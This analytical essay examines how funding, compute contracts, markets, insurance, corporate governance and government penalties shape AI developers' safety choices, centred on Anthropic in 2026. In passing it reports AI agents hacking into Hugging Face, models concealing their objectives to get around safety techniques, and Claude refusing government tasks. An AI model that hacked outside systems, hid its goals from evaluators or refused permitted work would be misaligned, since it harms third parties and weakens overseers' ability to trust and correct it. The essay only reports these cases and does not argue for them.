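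Amodei said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". He said the company made things harder for itself with its safety work, which he thought went further than other companies'. He also spoke of "the pressure to survive economically" and of trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes an earlier remark that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

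Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as unusually careful, and his talk of survival could equally support the view that a shortage of money is the problem. The timing counts against that reading, because Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round at about the same time as the interview and was not short of cash. The threat he describes is losing customers to rivals, and a tenfold growth target leaves very little room for a quarter of slow growth.

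### How compute commitments turn money into fixed costs

Plentiful money can also create a need for more money later. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that developers must book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. Suppliers often borrow to build that capacity and want a customer who is bound to pay for it. A developer with generous investors can afford to sign such contracts, and has reason to sign early because its rivals want the same chips. It must then pay for up to ten years, even if it loses funding or customers.

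Anthropic's commitments came to $895.4 billion when it amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Eight days later they were about $900.9 billion. Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of it is uncertain because it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or on contracts with termination rights, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, an investment newsletter.

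Other contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it promised to use but doesn't. Its contract with Google does so until 2033, and its contract with Amazon has similar terms until 2036, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story about the September draft. The contracts in that draft totalled $518 billion, and Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that sum or would owe it regardless of use.

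Anthropic's largest disclosed monthly bill is probably from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the rival model Grok. In September the agreements allowed for up to $84.5 billion of spending through 2029, and by late October the limit had risen to $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a cost of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

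Three months at that rate cost about $9.3 billion, whether or not Anthropic releases a new model. One agreement binds the company until January 2027 and the other until March. After that, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. If Anthropic decided to leave, it would pay roughly another $9.3 billion during the notice period.

### What a three-month delay would cost

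The table compares that bill with Anthropic's other obligations and its financial resources. The first two rows partly overlap, and the last row includes money Anthropic could borrow through a credit line.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Three months of SpaceXAI capacity at full delivery | $9.3bn |
| Payments expected under all commitments, October 2026 to September 2027, average per quarter | $17.5bn |
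| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, 30 September 2026 | $146.6bn |

The SpaceXAI bill would take more than half of a quarter's revenue but only about 6% of the money available at the end of September, before the November listing brought in more. Anthropic owes the $9.3 billion with or without the delay. During the delay, it could use the chips to carry out the tests or to run existing models for customers, who it says want more computing than it can supply.

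Anthropic would keep earning money from those models. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion from them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After also paying for partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and that margin held, it would keep about $11 billion over three months. That would cover SpaceXAI's bill but not the $17.5 billion expected under all the commitments, so Anthropic would have to draw on its savings, which it could do for years at that rate.

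A delay would mainly reduce Anthropic's growth. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If the delay prevented a rise of that size for one quarter, the loss would be about 4% of the money available in September. It would be much larger if customers left for good. Shareholders might lose more than the company, since a 1% fall in a $1.5 trillion valuation is $15 billion. Those shareholders include Anthropic's leaders and many of its staff.

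So Anthropic could afford to wait, at least for now, but its commitments make a long slowdown harder than a short one. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, so the company has to keep growing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, because its revenue varies with use while many of its costs don't.

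There is already some sign of this strain. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. This was the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (early press reports had said 11%). The obvious remedy is to sign more long contracts, but that adds to its fixed costs.

### Money for safety work and for waiting

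Money can also help safety. Anthropic can afford a pause that might close a small start-up, and its wealth pays for researchers, security and tests that a poor company would have to do without. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, as The Indian Express reports from the prospectus. OpenAI, also well funded, paused training more than once in 2026 and shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September.

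A rich developer can also spend a lot on safety even if safety is a small share of its budget. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If the week was typical, 6% of that would be about $350 million, which is more than most start-ups have in total.

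Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to use its money in this way. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this duty on the cover. The directors can therefore defend an expensive delay, although the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest.

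People who worry about rivalry can accept all of this and still argue that how much a developer loses by stopping depends on what its rivals do. A developer that stops alone may lose customers for good. If every developer stops for the same three months, customers have nowhere better to go, and most of the revenue is delayed rather than lost. Extra cash helps a company survive the loss but doesn't reduce it. The company may not even regard the cash as extra. While holding more than $100 billion, Anthropic still told investors that it had to divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety.

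The release of Claude Opus 5.5 is a difficult case for the view that ample funding makes developers more patient. The model came out ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace of AI development, and Reuters described the release as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic explained that the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, for which today's safeguards would not be enough. A company could reasonably hold to that distinction, but it leaves the current release schedule unchanged. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

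According to Wang and Soni, some analysts say that no leading developer would slow down if doing so gave its rivals an advantage. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this claim is too strong. But OpenAI already had a strong model on the market, so it probably had less to lose by holding back than a company that was behind would have.

The two views make different predictions about ordinary months. If having more money makes a developer more patient, it should test for longer after raising a large sum. If rivalry matters more, testing should get shorter when a competitor releases a better model, even at a company with plenty of cash. Both could be true, since a company's savings limit how long it can wait and its rivals affect how much it loses by waiting.

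### If capital became scarce for everyone

In late October 2026, money for AI began to look less plentiful. Investors sold technology shares, borrowing became more expensive and several companies postponed their listings, even as Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He may be exaggerating, since he sells computing capacity himself and would gain if smaller suppliers failed.

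If the shortage lasted and affected every developer, people who blame scarce money for carelessness would expect shorter tests and smaller safety teams, first at start-ups and companies with heavy losses. People who blame plentiful money and rivalry would expect smaller training runs, fewer developers and longer gaps between releases, leaving more time to check each model. In the race model with *e* = 1, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 25% when nobody knows anyone's capability. But a shortage could also increase enmity if the surviving developers thought investors would fund only the winner.

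Compute commitments would probably delay any slowdown. A developer that must pay Google for computing capacity whether or not it uses it saves little by training less, so it has a strong incentive to keep using the chips. But it could leave its more flexible contracts, and some capacity might never arrive. Anthropic warns that suppliers who can't get finance may deliver late, deliver less or not deliver at all. The developer would still have to pay its remaining bills, and it can cut a testing team far more easily than a ten-year contract. For a time, the industry could keep developing AI at nearly the same pace with fewer checks.

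The time developers spent testing each model before release, relative to its capability, would help show which view was right. Total spending on safety would be less useful, because either view could explain a fall. If testing time fell as funding shrank, a shortage of money would be the more likely cause of carelessness. If it rose because rivals had slowed down too, that would suggest rivalry had been keeping it short. The autumn of 2026 was too brief to settle the question, since within weeks of the sell-off Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned.

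## The view that investors, customers and insurers reward safety

Some people think that investors, customers and insurers mostly encourage AI developers to be careful, because they lose money when a model goes wrong. If a bank's AI agent leaks account details, for example, the bank has to compensate its customers and will probably look for another supplier. People who worry about scarce funding or rivalry tend instead to see investors and customers as pressing developers to hurry.

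Amodei has made this argument about Anthropic, saying that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in saying this because he sells such models, but his largest customers do have some power to insist on them. Only 250 customers were spending more than $10 million a year with Anthropic, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, from the Greek business site newmoney. A customer of that size can ask for test results before signing a contract and choose another supplier if the results are unsatisfactory.

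Investors worry more about lawsuits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recounts that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. An investor who expects a similar bill at an AI developer should offer less for its shares or ask for better testing first. An insurer can refuse to cover accidents until the developer adds safeguards. A developer that must raise money again next year has to listen to investors and insurers, while one living on past profits can ignore them. If they do care about safety, dependence on outside money makes a developer safer.

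### A model of customers who pay for safety

Tsoy (2026) works out part of this argument mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy considers a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes damages the agency's reputation or gets it penalized, for example by giving unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking.

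Everyone in the model tries to maximise profit, and they make their choices in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, for instance by collecting more examples of good answers.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider, and the two split the gain from the deal according to their bargaining power.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to pay for, which improves only its own chatbot.
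4. The agencies decide how many trips to sell.

Adding training examples makes accidents rarer, but each one helps less than the one before. The provider's examples help every agency at once, though they suit an agency's business less well than its own examples do.

In the basic version, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It can still charge more for a safer model, because such a model saves the agencies money on accidents or on their own training, and the provider can bargain for part of that saving. The agencies also have a reason to compete on safety, because one with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more trips, taking business from its rivals.

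### Ten travel agencies, with numbers

The numbers are invented, but the results follow from Tsoy's formulas. Ten agencies sell fairly similar trips, and a batch of safety examples costs $10,000. An agency's safety level, *N*, is the number of batches it has bought plus the number of batches the provider's training is worth to it. Accidents reduce its profit by $4 million divided by *N*. Its profit is highest at *N* = 20, where accidents cost it $200,000. Another batch would save it only about $9,500, less than the batch costs.

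Three-quarters of the profit that an agency loses through accidents goes to the other nine agencies. If all ten agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would ignore that share because it only moves between them. Each would then count a loss of $1 million divided by *N* and choose *N* = 10, and accidents would be twice as frequent as under competition. Competition for travellers therefore doubles the safety level.

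The provider's training raises every agency's level at once. Suppose that *n* batches from the provider are worth √(*n* + 1) to each agency, and that the provider gets 60% of the gain from each deal. If the provider buys eight batches for $80,000, the value of its training to each agency rises from 1 to 3. Each agency still aims for a level of 20, so it buys two fewer batches and saves $20,000. The provider gets $12,000 of each agency's saving, or $120,000 in total.

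Another 16 batches would cost the provider $160,000 and save the agencies $200,000, so the group would gain overall. But the provider would get only $120,000 of the saving, so it stops at eight batches. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for the extra training, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has decided how much to invest.

| | Each company decides for itself | All companies maximise joint profit |
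|---|---|---|
| Batches the provider buys | 8 | 24 |
| Batches each agency buys | 17 | 5 |
| Each agency's safety level | 20 | 10 |

The best level for profits may not be the best for travellers. The ideal level is about 19 if we count both the companies' profits and what travellers gain from the trips, so competition produces nearly the right level here. But that figure leaves out any harm that accidents do to travellers.

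Competition raises safety above the level that would maximise joint profit, but adding competitors can lower safety. If two agencies shared the market instead of ten, each would aim for a safety level of 30, because it would sell more trips and gain more from every cut in its costs. The provider would buy no extra training, because it would have only two customers to charge.

### Harm that no customer pays for

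Tsoy says the model covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophic risks. The model also has only one provider, so it does not show what happens when AI developers race each other. Tsoy argues informally that more providers would reduce fees without changing safety levels, as long as customers found it hard to switch. That condition fits Anthropic's pay-by-use customers poorly.

A more basic objection is that customers pay for safety only when accidents cost them money. If a travel agency's chatbot breaks into a stranger's server and nobody traces the attack, the agency loses nothing and has no reason to pay for a safer model. Economists call harm to people outside a deal an externality. Some customers want fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the quarter when its agents hacked into Hugging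 Face. It might have risen more without the attack, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

The usual proposal is to make developers liable for harm to outsiders, so that preventing the harm saves them money. Tsoy finds that liability doesn't always raise spending on safety. New liability encourages more training when training can prevent most accidents. When it can't, the extra cost makes the business less profitable, and safety investment may fall. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the provider's fee, because the provider passes the cost on to its customers.

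Liability also requires victims to show who harmed them and the developer to have enough money to pay. It can come very late. Meta's shareholders raised concerns for years before the company agreed to its settlement, and a developer's managers may have left by the time a court decides.

Reputation can work faster, since a customer can cancel the day after reading about an accident. It probably works best for common failures that customers see for themselves, like the chatbot's bad legal advice. A developer can go years without a disaster even if it takes few precautions, and customers can't easily tell whether it was careful or lucky.

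### When insurers make firms safer

An insurer has more reason than most customers to look closely at a rare danger, because it may have to pay for the damage. But insurance makes the insured firm less careful, since someone else will cover its losses. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this moral hazard.

Insurers can encourage safety by making a firm pay the first part of any loss, charging riskier firms more, inspecting firms, or refusing cover to those without certain safeguards. They can also refuse to pay for losses caused by gross negligence. Some have funded safety research or lobbied for stricter rules, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

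Other insurers have made matters worse. According to critics Trout cites, some set prices too low to win business, and some encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Hiding information would be especially harmful at an AI developer, where preventing an accident may depend on an engineer writing down an early warning sign.

Trout expects insurers to add little where accidents are small or hurt the firm's own customers, because customers already punish the firm for those. He thinks insurers can do most about catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where customers exert little pressure and managers are most likely to underestimate the danger. Tsoy's model omits these harms. They are also hard to insure, because insurers have few past claims to learn from and ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic risks.

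For that reason, Trout doesn't expect the market to provide this cover on its own. He proposes a law that would require it, with a single specialised insurer covering a few major AI developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to check their safety work. The law would rule out an insurer owned by a single developer, because that developer would in effect be insuring itself.

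### Compulsory cover for a small firm

Compulsory insurance could make the biggest difference to a firm too small to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a start-up with $20 million could cause $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and a $3 million safeguard would cut the chance of that damage from 2% to 0.5%. Limited liability caps the owners' loss at $20 million, so the safeguard reduces their expected loss by only $300,000, and they don't buy it.

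Now suppose the law requires cover for the full $1 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $20 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The start-up can save $15 million on the premium by spending $3 million on the safeguard. If it refuses, the premium will use up all its money and it will have to close.

The insurer must be able to check that the safeguard exists and works. If it can't, it will charge the same premium with or without the safeguard, and the owners will have even less reason to buy it than before, because an accident will no longer cost them anything. A legal minimum of $50 million in cover would also fail, because the safeguard would reduce the premium by only $750,000 and the start-up would still not buy it.

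Trout's proposal focuses on the major developers, so a small start-up might fall outside it. A catastrophe caused by a major developer's AI could cost far more than the $20 billion that Trout took as the limit of commercial cover, so the threat of a higher premium would reflect only part of the harm. An insurer might still improve safety by inspecting the developer.

### Legal forms that protect safety decisions

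Developers have also tried to deal with unpriced harm by giving their directors a duty to people other than investors. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. It warns that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for its mission, even if that hurts shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

This duty does more to permit caution than to enforce it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. If a Claude model damaged another company's servers, that company could seek compensation in the ordinary way, but it couldn't use the duty to force Anthropic to test for longer.

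Before the listing, Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of this legal form. November's sale, which exceeded the company's plans, showed little sign of that. Perhaps investors didn't expect the duty to cost them much.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's listing left public shareholders with little power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the share classes described in the prospectus. The public buys Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote on ordinary matters. The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1%. That share pays no dividends, and the company can't dilute its voting power by issuing new stock.

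Each founder still involved has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, which could give public investors influence.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders' votes decide the remaining seats.

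| Group | What it can decide | Limits on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Up to 49.9% of ordinary votes | The founders can outvote them |
| The seven founders | Ordinary votes and the minority of directors | They cannot choose most of the board |
| The trust | Who holds the majority of board seats | It has no vote on most other matters |
| The board | How the company is run, including who is chief executive | The trust can replace most of its members |
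| Amazon and Google, through Class N shares | Almost nothing | They vote only where the law requires it |

If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, they couldn't stop the release or dismiss him themselves. They could replace the directors they had elected with people willing to do either. But the model might be released before they had done so, and they would need to hear about the danger in time.

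It is less clear whether anyone can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can if employees support them. Employees other than the founders have Class E shares, which carry votes on a limited set of matters. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, but the trust agreement, which sets out the trust's own rules, was not public at the time. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees support it or stay neutral.

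The trustees' backgrounds matter as well. In late October, the trust had one vacant seat and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. The trust chose both of them for the board.

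These people are independent of the founders, but the founders can still help choose directors. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' special share will disappear once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so a buyer of shares could not replace all the directors at once.

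### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more formal power over the company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can also halt the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do directly. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so any dispute between the two would have been largely among the same people.

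OpenAI's foundation owns shares in the company, and a costly delay could reduce their value, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such stake. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, although Axios described Anthropic's status as "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so outsiders don't know whether a listing would change the foundation's powers.

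### Protection from careful investors

People who think investors reward care have a reason to dislike some of these arrangements. A founder with most of the votes can ignore shareholders who want more testing as well as those who want a faster release. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and the shareholders who raised concerns there could not force the company to act. Investors still buy shares in companies with this kind of control. Nearly half of the technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to data that Lichtenberg cites.

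The effect of founder control on safety therefore depends on what the founders want and what investors would otherwise have demanded. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, which should make them less tempted by a quick profit, but they may still care a great deal about beating OpenAI.

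## The view that fear of punishment keeps risks unreported

Anthropic's trustees could replace directors to stop a dangerous release, but only if somebody told them about the danger in time. An engineer would have to notice the danger, decide to report it and get the warning past several managers. The company's leaders would then decide whether to tell a regulator or the public. People who hold this view think each of those decisions depends mainly on what happened to the last person or company that reported a risk. If they are right, the leaders of even a rich developer with patient investors may not learn about its flaws.

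### When silence is cheaper

An invented example shows how punishment can backfire. A test would reveal that a developer's model sometimes breaks into other firms' servers. If the company reports and repairs the flaw, customers cancel $100 million of business. If it keeps quiet, the flaw has a 40% chance of coming to light anyway, in which case the company loses the same business and pays another $300 million for concealing it. A company that never ran the test has concealed nothing, so it would lose only the business if the flaw came to light.

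Now suppose the government introduces a $200 million fine for the flaw itself. The table gives the company's average cost if the flaw exists, excluding the price of the test.

| | Test and report | Test and conceal | Never test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine for the flaw | $100m | $160m | $40m |
| $200m fine for the flaw | $300m | $240m | $120m |
| Same fine, waived for companies that report | $100m | $240m | $120m |

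The fine makes a company that has found the flaw better off hiding it, when it would otherwise do better to report it. A heavier penalty for concealment would make reporting the better choice again, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to test for the flaw. Waiving the fine for companies that report makes testing and reporting the cheapest choice.

The example leaves out the main purpose of a fine, which is to make companies build safer models. It also assumes the company knows the penalties in advance, but the penalties Anthropic faced in 2026 were much harder to predict.

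### The Pentagon's demand

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed timeline of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than ordinary customers had. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

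Amodei told officials that, judging by Anthropic's training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. The dispute bears on disclosure because Anthropic, while limiting its customer's use of Claude, was also warning that customer about a weakness in its own product.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

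The Pentagon's stated reasons come largely from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He objected to the restrictions and wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the conversation.

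### Two courts, two explanations

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no sign that the Pentagon had worried about a supply chain risk before the argument became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin thought this was more consistent with a wish to make a public example of the company than with a real fear of sabotage.

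On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but under this law the company's motives didn't matter.

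The two judgments concern different designations, but both courts considered Michael's reasons and disagreed about the part speech had played. One court found retaliation, while a higher court rejected the claim on the designation before it. Michael still gives the terms of service as the reason, as he did on television on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

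In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

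### What other developers could learn from the case

If Lin's explanation is right, a developer that criticises the government in public may lose business for it. Under the D.C. Circuit's explanation, a developer can say what it likes as long as it doesn't restrict what the military does with its models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. That would discourage developers from reducing a risk by limiting use, but not necessarily from reporting one.

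Some of Anthropic's openness did count against it in court. The majority cited the company's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. In November a think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that describing safeguards and past failures vaguely is safer.

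The financial threat was serious at first. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The practical effect was narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a lawyers' summary of the case. Lin also blocked one of the two designations from March. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and the dispute didn't prevent its November listing. A start-up that relied on one big government customer might not have survived the first month of a similar dispute.

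The dispute gives other developers a reason to be quieter, but it doesn't show that any of them withheld a safety finding. Lin held that the penalties would discourage a person "of ordinary firmness" from speaking, which the government did not contest, but that legal test doesn't measure what companies did afterwards. Anthropic itself kept talking about the dangers of AI.

### The June export controls

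There is less evidence about why the government took its next action against Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic put the models back on sale.

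The government was already concerned about Anthropic's models for another reason. In May, Michael had called an earlier Mythos model a "separate national security moment" because it was skilled at finding weaknesses in software. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the export decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI czar David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but the results seem to have made little difference. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

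The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, which suggests that it was worried about powerful models in general. Hostility to Anthropic may have contributed to the controls, since Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April partly because of it. But this doesn't establish that the controls were a punishment, let alone a punishment for disclosing something.

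Whatever the motive for the controls, other developers may learn from them that the more convincingly a company shows its model can do harm, the stronger the case it gives a government for blocking sales. Blocking sales may sometimes be right, but a developer that expects it has a reason to publish weaker evidence or to avoid tests that would produce stronger evidence.

### Mixed signals in the autumn

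On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI that no court can enforce. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei had dined with Trump two days earlier, so relations between Anthropic and the White House were no longer entirely hostile.

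The same week, news emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating the whole industry. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* names Anthropic among the companies involved and adds that Trump had largely rejected calls for more regulation. Developers could also expect more questions from Congress after the Democrats won the November midterms, since a party that controls a chamber can hold hearings and demand documents.

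These signals make it harder for a developer to predict how much candour will hurt it. An auditor needs engineers to write down what went wrong, but the FTC or a congressional committee might later ask for the same records. A company that trusted the accord would keep detailed notes, while one more worried about the investigation might keep as few as possible.

Fear of punishment can also make a company disclose more. The threat of investor lawsuits is a reason to list risks in a prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of its prospectus's roughly 300 pages to risks. The company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how safe they were. It also warned that its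 dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation whoever won.

A company doesn't write a warning like that to please buyers, but lawyers draft these sections to protect the company. A general statement that models may conceal their objectives is also much less useful to a customer than an account of which model did so and how often. NDTV Profit notes that warnings about losing government support are routine in a prospectus.

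### What employees could lose

Employees usually have less money at stake than their employer, but it may be most of what they own. AI developers give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually, often over four years. An engineer who receives $4 million of shares and leaves after two years gives up $2 million, or $4 million if the price has doubled. She loses the same amount if the company dismisses her for complaining. She may also need a reference from her manager, in an industry with only a few large employers.

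Some employees accept the financial loss of leaving. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that safety researchers who left several developers between 2024 and 2026 have produced an unusually public record. Several of these researchers describe standards slipping as one release after another passed without a visible accident. Their accounts are not a fair sample of opinion inside the companies, because they come from people who chose to leave. They also don't show how many colleagues had similar worries but stayed for the money, or how many stayed because they thought the company was careful enough.

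Speaking as a group is safer for each person. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits on military use. The two companies might have disliked the publicity, but they could hardly dismiss hundreds of skilled people over a letter. Later, 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's penalties threatened to "chill open deliberation" about catastrophic misuse. An engineer who alone has seen a failed test doesn't have the protection of a group.

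### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once used a much stronger threat against people who left. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*, reported for Vox that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or they could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, declined to sign and said he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

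A non-disparagement clause of this kind can silence people without requiring anyone to lie. An ex-employee who says nothing about a rushed safety test looks the same as one who has nothing to report. Because the clause was secret, outsiders couldn't tell that it might be the reason for an ex-employee's silence.

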